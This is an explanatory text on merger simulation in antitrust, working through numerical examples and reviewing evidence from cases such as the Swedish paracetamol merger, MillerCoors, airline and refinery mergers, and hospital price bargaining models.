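A standard merger simulation first estimates demand, then infers marginal costs using an assumption about how firms compete, and then solves for prices under the new ownership (Chiang, Collison and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*).

Suppose the analyst of the two brands observes that each has a price of 40 and sells 60 units, and estimates that a firm loses 2 sales when it raises its price by 1. If the firms set their prices independently, the first condition implies a markup of 60/2 = 30, so marginal cost must be 40 − 30 = 10. The analyst then uses the same marginal cost in the condition for a single owner and forecasts a price of 55 for each brand after the merger.

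Demand cannot be estimated reliably by comparing prices with sales alone. A company whose advertising has just made its brand popular may raise the price and still sell more, which would make it look as if the higher price had increased demand. The analyst needs something that affects prices without changing how much people want the product. In their study of Swedish painkillers, *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013) used the number of competing products, because a brand with more close rivals has less freedom to raise its price. This works only if companies do not add or withdraw products in response to the same changes in popularity.

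The analyst can also lower the merged firm's costs in the model to allow for savings. In the two-brand example, keeping the price at 40 after the merger would require a saving of 30 per unit, which is three times the marginal cost, and the merged firm would charge 50 even if its marginal cost fell to zero.

### The shape of the demand curve

Data from before a merger show how buyers respond to prices near the current ones. Prices after the merger may be far higher, so the forecast depends on how the analyst extends the demand curve. Economists describe the shape of this extension by its curvature, meaning how quickly buyers' sensitivity changes as the price rises.

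The table shows three ways to extend demand in the two-brand example. At a price of 40, all three give sales of 60 units per brand and the same response to a small price change, so they all imply a marginal cost of 10. No amount of data from prices close to 40 could show which one is correct.

| Assumed demand | Price after the merger | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 52 | 30% |
| Linear, as in the formulas above | 55 | 37.5% |
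| Constant percentage loss | 70 | 75% |

In a logit model, each buyer picks one product or buys nothing, and customers who leave a product spread over the other options in proportion to those options' shares. Here there are 180 potential buyers, of whom 60 buy nothing at first. As both prices rise, a growing share of the customers a brand loses stop buying altogether, which discourages the owner from raising prices much further. In the last row, each increase of 1 in both prices reduces the remaining sales by a sixtieth. Each increase therefore loses fewer sales than the one before, so the owner raises prices further.

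A saving of 30 would keep the price at 40 in all three cases, because the saving needed depends only on how buyers respond at current prices. An authority that is unsure about the curvature of demand can therefore still judge whether a saving that large is believable. Curvature does affect how much of a smaller saving the merged firm would pass on to buyers, which is half if demand is linear and all of it in the constant-percentage case.

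Linear demand also has a price at which a buyer stops buying a product altogether and can't cut back any further. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) derives linear demand from the choices of individual buyers, and notes that substitution between products may differ before and after a merger. When buyers drop out, the analyst has to recalculate the demand slopes at every price the computer tries.

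The forecast also depends on which products the model treats as close substitutes. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) simulated what would happen if one owner controlled the self-help book *Dopamine Detox* and one other book. For mergers with each of two books in the same genre, a plain logit model forecast price increases of 3% and 3.7%. A model that used customers' reviews to judge which books are similar forecast increases of 5.6% and 8.9%. An authority that challenged every merger with a forecast increase of at least 5% would have challenged neither merger under the first model and both under the second. Because the mergers are hypothetical, the simulations show that the choice of model matters but not which model is right.

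### Inferring costs from the wrong conduct

Suppose the two firms have secretly been colluding and already charge 55, the price that maximizes their joint profit. Each sells 45 units. An analyst who believes that they price independently will infer a markup of 45/2 = 22.5 and a marginal cost of 32.5. Using that cost, the analyst will predict that a single owner would charge 66.25, a rise of 20%. The merger would not actually change the price, because 55 is already what a single owner would charge.

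| How the firms really behave | Price before | What the analyst assumes | Inferred cost | Forecast price after merger | True price after merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40 | Independent pricing | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Independently | 40 | Collusion | −20 | 40 | 55 |
| Colluding | 55 | Independent pricing | 32.5 | 66.25 | 55 |
| Colluding | 55 | Collusion | 10 | 55 | 55 |

An analyst who knows the firms' costs can forecast the price after the merger correctly even with a mistaken assumption about their conduct, as happened in the example market. But when the analyst infers costs from prices, a mistake about conduct leads to a mistake about costs, which then causes an error in the forecast.

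An analyst can spot the mistake in the second row because the cost is negative. Nothing looks wrong in the third row, because 32.5 is an ordinary cost for a product that sells at 55. The analyst would have to learn from company accounts or an engineer that the real figure is nearer 10. There are more formal tests of conduct, but they need data that an authority may not have.

### Painkillers in Sweden

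In April 2009 the Swedish competition authority allowed GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) to buy AstraZeneca Tika. They were the only two companies selling over-the-counter paracetamol in Sweden, and paracetamol made up 42% of the over-the-counter painkiller market. Björnerstedt and Verboven had simulated the merger for the authority during its investigation. Two years later they collected the new prices, so this is one of the few cases where researchers can check a forecast made before the merger.

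They used a nested logit model, in which customers who leave a product are more likely to choose another of the same kind. Swedish shoppers preferred to switch to another brand with the same active substance and the same form, such as ordinary or fizzy tablets. The merging companies were therefore each other's closest rivals.

Björnerstedt and Verboven estimated two versions of their model. In the first, a buyer spends a fixed sum on the chosen brand and so buys fewer tablets if the price goes up. In the second, a buyer takes one unit whatever the price. Without cost savings, the first version predicted that the price of paracetamol would rise by 34%, and the second predicted only 13%. Part of the gap comes from the curvature of demand, but buyers' estimated sensitivity to price was also far higher in the second version. Björnerstedt and Verboven preferred the first version because it implied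 an average markup of 49% of the price, broadly in line with the cost information the companies had supplied. The second implied 16%, which was much too low.

The price jumped within a month of the merger and stayed up. The table compares the forecast from the preferred version of the model with the actual price change from the two years before the merger to the two years after.

| | Forecast | Actual |
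|---|---|---|
| Average price of paracetamol | +34% | +42% |
| AstraZeneca Tika's prices | +21% | +43% |
| GSK's prices | +60% | +46% |
| Average price of ibuprofen | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Average price of aspirin-type products | +0.8% | +11% |
| Paracetamol's share of tablets sold | −7.1 points | −3.3 points |

In the published version (2016), Björnerstedt and Verboven report a 40% increase for the merging firms. With either figure, the average forecast was good for a change this large, but the forecasts for the individual companies were not. The model predicted a bigger increase for GSK, the smaller firm, because small firms in a logit model start with lower markups than large ones, and after a merger the model makes the markups equal. Equal markups follow from the mathematical form of the model, and the merged company evidently did not price that way.

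At about the same time, the Swedish medicines agency made companies sell smaller packs, and GSK cut its packs from 30 tablets to 20 while barely lowering the price of a pack. GSK blamed packaging costs, but makers of aspirin-type painkillers also had to shrink their packs, and their prices rose much less. Relative to the competing products, the price of paracetamol rose by 35%, almost exactly as forecast. This comparison understates the merger's effect if competitors also raised their prices because of the merger.

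They may have done so, since prices of aspirin-type products rose by far more than independent pricing would explain. During the investigation, Björnerstedt and Verboven had also tried a version in which every company gives its rivals' profits 75% of the weight of its own, before and after the merger. In the two-brand example, firms that did this would charge 50, and a merger would raise the price by only 5. For Sweden, this version lowered the forecast price increase for paracetamol to 28% and raised the forecast for aspirin-type products to 3%, still well below the actual 11%. Its average markup of 76% was also compatible with the companies' cost information, so the cost check that ruled out the second demand model could not show how the companies competed.

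### Airlines, motor oil and syrup

Simulation did worse in an earlier test. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulated and actual fares for five US airline mergers of the 1980s and concluded that the standard method did not generally forecast accurately. A working-paper version, which covered six mergers, was more favorable. It found that the change of ownership could explain a large part of the fare increases, and attributed most of the rest to changes in costs or conduct.

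The errors were still large. Weinberg and Hosken (2008) report in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* that, across the six mergers, simulations with a nested logit model predicted fare changes that were too low every time, by 11 percentage points on average. A more flexible demand model missed by 9 points. Better demand estimates therefore helped only a little, as one would expect if the errors came mainly from assumptions about costs or conduct.

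Chiang and colleagues returned to airlines with a method that does not assume how firms compete. They trained a neural network to predict fares from market shares, ownership, cost data and the responsiveness of demand, and used it to forecast the effect of the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways. Its median forecast was a fare increase of 2.05%, compared with 1.45% from the standard Bertrand simulation. The actual effect was estimated at 2.92% by comparison with other routes. Both forecasts were too low, but the neural network's average squared error across routes was more than 80% smaller than the Bertrand simulation's.

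The network can learn how ownership affects fares because airlines compete on many routes, and the set of airlines varies from route to route. It would learn much less from data on a single national market for painkillers. Chiang and colleagues themselves suggest relying on theory when a merger would create a market structure very different from any in the data.

Weinberg and Hosken's own tests covered two mergers of well-known American brands. One put Pennzoil and Quaker State motor oil under the same owner, and the other did the same for Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth breakfast syrup. Weinberg and Hosken estimated demand in three ways, using only data from before the mergers. For motor oil, most of the simulated price increases were below 5%, while actual prices rose by about 4% to 8%. For syrup, most of the simulated increases were between 5% and 20%, but the actual price did not rise.

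An authority relying on these forecasts that could challenge only one of the mergers would have picked the wrong one. Weinberg and Hosken found that shifts in demand after the mergers explained little of the error. Marginal costs would have had to change by more than 15% to reconcile the forecasts with the outcomes, and they considered a change that large implausible for bottling oil or syrup. They also mention more encouraging results, including a study of breakfast cereal by Aviv Nevo, whose simulations of two mergers came close to the actual price changes. Nevo's main aim, however, was to demonstrate the method rather than test it.

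### MillerCoors and the price of beer

In June 2008 the US Department of Justice let SABMiller and Molson Coors, the second- and third-largest brewers in the country, combine their American operations in a joint venture called MillerCoors. *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, published by Microeconomic Insights, describes the reasoning. The venture could reduce shipping costs by brewing Coors at Miller's plants, closer to its customers. Miller and Coors also seemed to compete mainly with the market leader, Anheuser-Busch, and much less with each other. On this reasoning, the venture would add only small terms to the pricing conditions and would lower costs, so there was little reason to expect a large price increase.

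MillerCoors's beer prices rose abruptly soon after the joint venture began, and Anheuser-Busch's rose too. In *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, Miller and Weinberg (2017) tested whether a move from one Bertrand equilibrium to another could explain the increases, and rejected that explanation. They estimate that prices were 6% to 8% higher than they would have been if the brewers had kept pricing independently.

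The price charged by the firm outside a merger can indicate whether the remaining firms still compete. Suppose three firms sell one brand each at a marginal cost of 10, and a firm that raises its price by 1 loses 2 sales, with half a sale going to each rival. If each firm sells 60 units when all three charge 40, then 40 is the equilibrium price. If two of the firms merge and competition continues, they raise their price to 45.2, and the third firm raises its price only to 41.3. If the merger instead leads the two remaining companies to stop competing, the price of all three brands rises to 55. A standard merger simulation cannot produce the second outcome because it changes who owns the brands but assumes that firms compete as they did before.

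Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021), in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, model how brewers might keep prices up without a formal agreement. One firm, the leader, proposes an amount to add to the independent price, and the others go along as long as undercutting would not be more profitable. With fewer firms, the leader can propose a larger addition without giving any firm a reason to undercut. This fits the Justice Department's later allegation that Anheuser-Busch announced its yearly price changes in advance as a signal and that MillerCoors tended to follow. In the model, leadership increased profits by 17% over independent pricing in 2006 and 2007, and by 22% in 2010 and 2011. Mergers raise prices through price leadership even when their cost savings would have offset the increase under independent pricing.

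Brewers may have priced independently before 2008. Weinberg and Hosken cite work by Christian Rojas which found that a model of independent pricing predicted well how beer prices changed after an earlier, large increase in the US beer tax, while models of collusion did not. A forecaster who relied on that evidence in 2008 would have had good reason to assume independent pricing, but would have been wrong about how brewers set prices afterwards.

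Another study of MillerCoors looks more favourable to the Justice Department. In *Efficiencies Brewed*, Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2013) compared parts of the country where the venture greatly increased concentration or shortened shipping distances with parts where it did not. On average, the increase in concentration raised prices by about 2%, and the savings from shorter shipping lowered them by nearly as much. The two findings can be reconciled, because if the large brewers began to compete less everywhere at once, prices would rise in every region and a comparison between regions could miss the increase. The department seems to have been about right on the effects it considered, but it left out the effect on how the remaining brewers competed.

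### When firms choose capacity

The Bertrand model suits cement or petrol less well than painkillers, because different suppliers' products are much alike and a plant already at capacity cannot produce more for years. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that the Cournot model can be right for such industries even if firms set prices. In their model, firms first build capacity and then compete on price, and the outcome is the one the Cournot model predicts.

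In the example market, suppose that q²/2 is the cost of building capacity for q units and that production is free afterwards. If each firm has built capacity for 25 units and both charge 50, buyers take all 50 units. Neither firm gains by undercutting, because it has nothing more to sell. A firm that charges 51 sells only 24 units, and its revenue falls from 1,250 to 1,224. The price therefore stays at the Cournot level of 50 even though the firms compete on price. They do not build more capacity because they foresee that it would lower the price.

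The result depends on how buyers share out the cheaper firm's output when it can't serve everyone. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that the buyers who value the good most get it first, but under other rules the outcome can be more competitive than Cournot. Spare capacity matters more in practice. If each firm in the example already had capacity for 100 units, the two would undercut each other until the price reached the cost of production. A forecast therefore depends on how full the plants are and how long it takes to build another one.

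Oil refining resembles cement in these respects. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Greenfield, Kreisle and Williams studied Tesoro's 2013 purchase of BP's Los Angeles refinery. They simulated it with a standard Cournot model and with one in which large refiners choose their output while smaller suppliers take the price as given. The acquisition had little if any effect on petrol prices in Los Angeles. This was enough to reject the standard model's forecast, but not that of the model with price-takers, which also gave more believable profit margins.

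In the example market, a merger of two of the three strategic owners raised the price by about 6. If the third owner is instead a price-taker, the forecast price rises from 30 to 33.3, about half as much, because the third plant expands more readily when the merged firm cuts its output.

In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission failed to convince a court to block a merger of two refiners that supplied Albuquerque, New Mexico. Economists for both sides had forecast the effect on prices. Nicholas Kreisle later compared their forecasts with what happened and found little sign of an anticompetitive price increase. Kreisle also found that small price effects are hard to measure even with plentiful data, so a case like this can show that a forecast of a large increase was wrong but cannot easily distinguish a forecast of zero from one of 1%.

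### A hundred mergers, and the alternatives to simulation

Researchers tend to study mergers that looked dangerous or had good data, so single cases are a poor guide to how well simulation works in general. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* by Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The simulated price changes were typically larger than the actual ones, so the syrup merger was closer to the norm than the Swedish painkiller merger.

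Some of this bias may come from which mergers go ahead. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) estimates that US agencies act as if they challenge mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5% or 6%. If a simulation predicts a 15% price increase for each of two mergers, and the agency learns that one will bring large cost savings, it will probably challenge the other. Only the merger for which 15% was too high will then end up in the data. The simulations might have been more accurate for the mergers that never happened, but there are no post-merger prices to check them against.

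The same 2023 study found that completed mergers changed prices by an average of between −0.6% and 1.0%, but the effects of individual mergers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7.5 percentage points. Always predicting no change would therefore be nearly right on average but useless to a competition authority, which needs to know which mergers will raise prices most.

The best argument for simulation is that it identifies mergers with large price changes more reliably than the usual alternatives. One alternative presumes harm whenever a merger pushes concentration above some threshold. Another is a shortcut that stops after the first round of reactions. In the two-brand example, half of the customers who leave one brand buy the other, which has a markup of 30, so the merger gives the owner the same reason to raise prices as a cost increase of 15 would. Bhattacharya and colleagues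 found that full simulations did better than both methods in the sample of 101 mergers. If the forecasts are usually too high but still tend to rank the worst mergers highest, an authority can correct for the bias by setting a higher threshold for the predicted price increase. The simulations ranked the motor oil and syrup mergers in the wrong order, but those were only two mergers.

Simulation can also be used when nothing comparable has happened before. Leonard and Zona note that natural experiments sometimes exist, for example when two retailers already compete in some towns and not in others. In Sweden, there was no earlier merger of the only two paracetamol sellers to learn from. Leonard and Zona present simulation as a complement to company documents and other evidence, and the beer case shows why an authority needs both. An authority might learn from documents that firms watch and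 follow each other's price announcements, which a model of independent pricing leaves out.

However, Andrews and Ormosi (2025) report in *Merger simulations in EU merger control* that the use of simulations has declined since the late 2010s, and that 25 years have passed since one first appeared in a European Commission merger decision.

People who simulate a merger also have to state their assumptions, though they may still choose poor ones. Björnerstedt and Verboven gave the Swedish authority four forecasts for a merger without cost savings, all of them price increases of between 13% and 34%. To get a forecast of no increase from their preferred demand model, they had to assume that costs would fall by a quarter and that the companies were already partly coordinating their prices. The authority cited the simulation as evidence that prices need not rise much. It also expected new sellers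 to enter the market once the state pharmacy monopoly ended, but few did, and the first arrived late.

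## Forecasting negotiated prices in health care

An American hospital negotiates a price with each private health insurer, unlike a painkiller company, which sets a price that shoppers can accept or refuse. The insurer then adds the hospital to its network, the list of hospitals its customers can use. Garmon explains that in most states no regulator controls these prices. Private insurers and patients pay for about 40% of US hospital care.

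The Bertrand model fits these markets poorly because patients pay little of the price of the hospital they choose. A patient who owes the same flat fee at every hospital in the network has no reason to care whether the insurer pays $15,000 or $25,000. Suppose a hospital with 100 patients would lose only one for every $1,000 it added to its price. Under the pricing condition for manufactured goods, its profit-maximizing markup would be $100,000 per patient.

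Actual hospital markups are far smaller than the Bertrand model implies. *Simulating Hospital Merger Simulations* (Balan and Brand, 2018) cites figures that put the average payment for a patient with employer insurance at $18,338 in 2014 and the typical markup at about half the price. Hospitals charge less than the model implies because an insurer can leave a hospital out of its network if it finds the price too high.

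### Nash bargaining and Nash equilibrium

Suppose adding a hospital to its network would earn an insurer an extra 30 before it pays the hospital, and treating the patients costs the hospital nothing. Any fee between 0 and 30 makes both sides better off than no deal. Nash equilibrium does not narrow this range. If both sides write down a fee and the deal goes ahead only when the numbers match, then 5, 15 and 25 are all equilibria, since neither side gains by changing its number alone.

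Nash bargaining, which Nash proposed in separate work in 1950, is a rule that picks one of these fees. It chooses the fee t that maximizes

t^b × (30 − t)^(1 − b)

The first term is the hospital's gain from the deal and the second is the insurer's. The number b is the hospital's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. The solution is t = 30b, so with equal weights the fee is 15.

The fee also depends on what each side would get without the deal. If the hospital could earn 10 by filling the same beds with other patients, the deal would create a gain of only 20. Each side would get half of that, so the fee would be 10 + 10 = 20. A non-profit hospital may care about more than profit, in which case the analyst would have to count its other aims as part of its gain. Both sides also need a fair idea of what the deal is worth, and insurers as inexperienced as those on California's exchange in its first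 years may well lack one.

Something close to this rule can emerge when two sides take turns making offers. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, either side can reject an offer and make its own in the next round, but delay makes a deal worth less to both. If each round of delay shrinks the 30 by 10%, the side that makes the first offer gets 15.8, and the other side accepts 14.2 because it could not do better by waiting. If each round shrinks the 30 by only 1%, the split is 15.1 to 14.9. As the rounds get shorter, the result approaches the Nash bargain. A side that minds waiting less gets more, so the bargaining weight can be interpreted as a measure of patience.

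### Putting many bargains together

A hospital's value to an insurer depends on which other hospitals are in the network, so an analyst can't study one negotiation by itself. In 1988 Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky proposed the solution that economists now call Nash-in-Nash. The outcome is an equilibrium when every pair of negotiators has struck a Nash bargain, taking all the other deals as given.

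Suppose an insurer's network is worth 100 with both of a town's hospitals, 70 with one and 0 with neither. The hospitals have no costs, and all bargaining weights are equal. When the insurer negotiates with one hospital, it expects to have the other, so the deal adds 100 − 70 = 30. The insurer and the hospital split this equally, so the fee is 15. The other hospital also gets 15, and the insurer keeps 70.

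If the hospitals merge and offer the insurer both or neither, the insurer would have no network without a deal. The deal is therefore now worth 100, and the merged hospitals get 50. Their income rises by two-thirds, although they treat the same patients in the same buildings.

The merger raises the fees because the hospitals are partial substitutes for each other. Only the value of a network with one hospital varies in the table.

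| Value with one hospital | Fee for each separate hospital | Total before the merger | Total after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 35 | 70 | 50 |

In the last row, the hospitals are complements, as they might be if one delivered babies, the other treated cancer, and employers insisted on both. Each separate hospital can threaten to take away 70 of the 100, which makes 140 between them, but the merged hospitals can threaten to take away only 100. The merger therefore lowers the total, as the merger of copper and zinc producers did in Cournot's example. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) makes this argument for suppliers in general, and notes that the FTC assumes all-or-nothing bargaining when it evaluates hospital mergers.

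If the merged owner in the first row had to negotiate a separate fee for each hospital, taking the other fee as given, each hospital would again get 15. The remedy in the Evanston case is based on this idea. Separate negotiation works in this example because the insurer pays a fixed sum. Real contracts usually set a price per admission, and then the owner still gains something from the merger, because if an insurer drops one hospital, some of the patients go to the owner's other hospital and the owner is paid for treating them there.

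Competition between insurers also affects the bargain between a hospital and an insurer. In Balan and Brand's model, patients may switch insurers to keep a hospital they like. If 30 of a hospital's 100 patients would switch, the hospital loses only 70 patients when talks fail, while the insurer loses customers to its rivals. The model therefore has two linked equilibria, one in the hospital bargains and one in the premiums that competing insurers set.

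### Estimating a hospital's importance to patients

Analysts rarely know what a network is worth to an insurer, but they often have hospital discharge records, which show where patients live and which hospital they used. They can use these records to estimate the probability that each kind of patient will choose each hospital, and from that calculate how much worse off patients would be if a hospital left the network. Economists call this loss the hospital's willingness-to-pay measure because it represents what people would pay to keep the hospital available.

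In the logit model, each hospital has an attractiveness score V for a given patient, and the value of a network is the logarithm of the sum of e^V over its hospitals. A hospital that the patient would choose with probability s accounts for a share s of that sum. Removing it leaves 1 − s, so the value of the network falls by:

ln(1/(1 − s))

Suppose all of a city's patients are alike, and choose hospital A with probability 40%, B with 40% and C with 20%. Losing A alone would reduce a patient's expected utility by ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, and so would losing B alone. Losing both would reduce it by ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, well over twice as much, because patients who can't use A can no longer switch to B.

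These numbers have no natural unit, so the analyst compares hospital systems in the area to estimate how much prices rise with willingness to pay per patient treated, after adjusting for differences in cost. The merger adds 1.61 − 1.02 = 0.59 per patient in the city, or 0.73 per patient treated at A or B, who are 80% of the total. If prices in those systems rise by $3,000 for each extra unit, the forecast price increase is about $2,200.

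Now suppose half the patients live in the north of the city and half in the south. In the north, 80% of patients choose A and none consider B; in the south, 80% choose B and none consider A. The rest choose C. The market shares are still 40%, 40% and 20%, so any measure based on citywide shares would give the same result for the merger as before. But no patient would replace one merging hospital with the other, so the forecast increase is zero.

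In the 1990s, courts relied on much cruder evidence about where patients go. A common test expanded the market area until few patients left it for care, which often produced enormous markets. When the only two hospitals in Poplar Bluff, Missouri, wanted to merge, an appeals court counted hospitals in Cape Girardeau, 85 miles away, and St. Louis, 150 miles away, as competitors because many local patients used them. Garmon reports that in six of the eight cases the authorities lost in that period, the courts thought enough competitors would remain. A patient's trip to St. Louis for a rare operation is weak evidence of where others would go with pneumonia. The willingness-to-pay measure can account for this difference if the analyst estimates choices separately for different kinds of patients.

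Keith Brand extended the method to allow for the prices of competing hospitals. A hospital with expensive rivals can charge more, so if a merger raises the prices of two hospitals, their rivals will raise theirs somewhat too, which lets the merged hospitals raise their prices a little more.

A third method, upward pricing pressure, needs neither a regression nor data on other hospitals. It assumes that the merged hospitals keep bargaining separately and calculates the first effect of the merger on the price of hospital A as:

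(1 − b) × (share of A's patients who would go to B if A were unavailable) × (B's markup)

Suppose both hospitals charge $18,000 and have a marginal cost of $9,000, and 20% of A's patients would go to B. If an insurer drops A, the common owner now recovers 20% of B's $9,000 margin, or $1,800, for each patient A loses. The owner therefore loses less if negotiations fail, and with equal bargaining weights the negotiated price rises by half of the $1,800, which is $900, or 5%. For a manufacturer that posts its prices, the full $1,800 would act like a cost increase.

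### When patients pay a share of the price

Some insurance plans charge patients coinsurance, a percentage of the hospital's price, instead of a flat fee. Patients then have a reason to choose a cheaper hospital, so a hospital negotiating its price has to consider losing patients as well as losing its contract with the insurer.

Suppose a hospital with 100 patients, a price of $18,000 and a marginal cost of $9,000 per patient is considering asking for $1,000 more. If patients pay a flat fee, the hospital keeps them all and earns $100,000 more. If they pay coinsurance, suppose two patients leave for every extra $100 they have to pay. With 10% coinsurance, the hospital loses two patients and gains $80,000. With 50% coinsurance, it loses ten, and the $90,000 it gains from the rest equals the profit it loses on those ten. The hospital would then gain nothing from the full $1,000 increase even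 if the insurer agreed to it, although a smaller increase could still raise its profit slightly.

In *Mergers When Prices Are Negotiated* (2015), Gautam Gowrisankaran, Aviv Nevo and Robert Town model insurers and hospitals bargaining over prices, with patients who pay coinsurance responding to the result. Both the threat of exclusion and the patients' response can therefore restrain prices. Garmon describes the willingness-to-pay approach and an alternative based on posted prices as special cases of this model. The first applies when patients pay nothing extra for an expensive hospital, which leaves only the threat of exclusion, and the second applies when hospitals have all the bargaining power, which leaves only the patients' response.

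Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town estimated the model with insurance claims from Northern Virginia. They calculated that a tenfold increase in coinsurance would lower hospital prices by 16%, a modest gain for a change that would expose sick people to much larger bills. They also found that a hospital acquisition the FTC had challenged there would have raised prices significantly, even if the hospitals had been made to bargain separately. The hospitals had abandoned the deal, so there are no post-merger prices to compare with the forecast.

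Coinsurance protects buyers less after close competitors merge, because some patients who leave one of the merged hospitals over its price go to the other, and the owner still earns a markup on them.

### If one negotiation fails

Nash-in-Nash assumes that each pair takes the other deals as given even if its own talks break down. In the two-hospital example, if the insurer fails to agree with hospital A, it expects to keep paying hospital B 15, which leaves it 55 of the 70 that a network with B alone is worth. But B would then be the insurer's only hospital and might well ask for more than 15.

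Suppose everyone expects B to renegotiate. Alone with the insurer, B would get half of 70, leaving the insurer with 35 instead of 55. The insurer pays more from the start because its fallback is worse. Both sides gain equally when each hospital's fee is 21.7, since the insurer then keeps 56.7, which is 21.7 more than its fallback of 35. This division is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

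| | Total for separate hospitals | Total for merged hospitals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other fees stay fixed if talks fail (Nash-in-Nash) | 30 | 50 | 67% |
| The remaining hospital renegotiates (Shapley value) | 43.3 | 50 | 15% |

The merged hospitals get 50 in both cases, since no other hospital is left to renegotiate. The cases differ only in how much the separate hospitals got before the merger. Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019), in *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, argue that firms in the Nash-in-Nash model behave as if they were bargaining against themselves. This makes the market look more competitive before a merger, and the merger look more harmful, than in their Shapley-based alternative.

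Some economists defended the assumption by imagining that a firm sends a different representative to each negotiation and that the representatives can't talk to one another, which is an unrealistic description of an insurer. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2019), in *“Nash-in-Nash” Bargaining*, showed that the result does not depend on this story. They extended Rubinstein's alternating-offers model to many firms on each side. A firm can use what it learns in one negotiation in all the others, and can reject several offers at once. If the rounds are short, there is an equilibrium in which everyone agrees immediately on fees close to the Nash-in-Nash ones.

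Their model produces this result because rejecting an offer leads to a counteroffer a moment later rather than a lasting breakdown, and the deals others have signed remain in place. An insurer negotiating with A therefore compares agreement now with agreement slightly later, and B has no opportunity to demand more.

The result also requires that the hospitals are not too strongly complementary. It holds if any group of hospitals adds at least as much to the network as the sum of what each would add if it joined last. This is true in the main example, where the two hospitals add 100 together and each adds 30 when it joins last. Collard-Wexler and colleagues show that the result can also hold with some complementarity. But if a network with only one of the two hospitals were worth nothing and each hospital had a bargaining weight of 0.6, each would get 60. The insurer would owe 120 for a network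 worth 100, and would do better to sign with neither.

A more serious limitation for hospital forecasts is that the proof covers only fixed-sum payments. Collard-Wexler and colleagues say it excludes certain markets where contracts set a price per unit and buyers then compete for customers on price. American insurers typically pay hospitals per admission and compete on premiums, so the proof supports the general approach more than the particular models analysts use.

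An analyst can check the contracts to see which assumption is more accurate. If B's price is fixed for another three years, the insurer can rely on that price while it negotiates with A. If all the contracts expire together, or B can reopen its contract when the network changes, B will probably ask for more. If this is unclear from the contracts, the two rows of the table suggest how wide the forecast range may need to be.

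### A test in simulated markets

Balan and Brand tested analysts' shortcuts for forecasting the price effects of hospital mergers in simulated markets, where they could compute those effects. They created 9,000 markets, each with 500,000 consumers, twelve hospitals and between one and nine insurers. They used a detailed Nash-in-Nash model to compute prices before and after every possible merger of two hospital systems, 231,925 mergers in all. They then applied the shortcuts to data that an analyst might have before each merger and compared the forecasts with the price changes in the model.

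The mergers raised prices by a median of 0.4%, and only a tenth raised them by 5% or more. The average increase was 0.1% when fewer than 5% of one system's patients would have gone to the other, and 10.1% when at least 30% would have.

The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true price increase, so a forecast of 4.25% for a true increase of 5% is an error of −15%. The last two columns show what would happen if an authority challenged every merger with a forecast increase above 5%. For comparison, the last row applies the concentration thresholds from the 2010 US merger guidelines.

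| Method | Average error, true increase near 5% | Average error, true increase near 20% | Mergers of 5% or more that it misses | False alarms among challenged mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | −15% | −17% | 25% | 10% |
| Willingness to pay, with rivals' prices | +17% | +13% | 2% | 19% |
| Upward pricing pressure | +35% | −25% | 4% | 37% |
| Concentration thresholds | – | – | 40% | 74% |

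The two willingness-to-pay methods had fairly stable biases of around −15% and +14%, which an analyst could correct for. Brand's version was more consistent, with half of its forecasts within about 14% of the true increase, compared with 19% to 25% for the simpler version across the larger mergers. The error of upward pricing pressure changes sign, probably in part because the method ignores the extra leverage of an all-or-nothing offer, which matters most when the merging hospitals are close substitutes.

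Balan and Brand made the test hard in some respects. The analyst always assumed equal bargaining weights, although the hospitals' true weight could be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. But the analyst had advantages that no real analyst has, such as knowing the correct form of patients' preferences and seeing every hospital's prices and costs without error. When Balan and Brand added errors to the cost data, the simpler willingness-to-pay method did better than Brand's version.

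The artificial markets also omit some complications of real ones. All insurers in a market are alike, every hospital joins every network, patients pay no coinsurance, and only one kind of illness requires a hospital stay. If real bargaining differs from the model in ways that matter, a shortcut can reproduce the model almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Balan and Brand therefore treat a good result only as a reason to be more confident in the shortcuts, although a bad result would have been nearly enough to reject them.

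### Tests against real mergers

Garmon compared forecasts with actual price changes after 28 hospital mergers, measuring those changes relative to similar hospitals that had not merged. Twelve of the mergers took place in North Carolina and Missouri between 1997 and 2001, when hospitals had less reason to fear a legal challenge, and 16 took place between 2007 and 2012. Garmon used only data that an authority could expect to have early in an investigation.

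Willingness to pay and upward pricing pressure were better than traditional concentration measures at identifying mergers that might harm competition. However, they were only imprecisely related to actual price changes, and the relationship depended on how Garmon measured prices. Full merger simulation performed poorly, as it had in an earlier draft that covered 26 mergers. Garmon suggests in both versions that the reason may be a lack of data, since the simulations did not use the detailed insurance claims that Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town had.

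Garmon agrees with Balan and Brand that the newer measures rank mergers better than concentration does. They disagree about how well a forecast can predict the size of a price increase, which is unsurprising because they used different benchmarks. Balan and Brand tested how closely a shortcut matches a full bargaining model, while Garmon tested it against actual price changes. Garmon's test includes more sources of error, because the bargaining model may be wrong, the data are incomplete, and prices change for reasons unrelated to competition.

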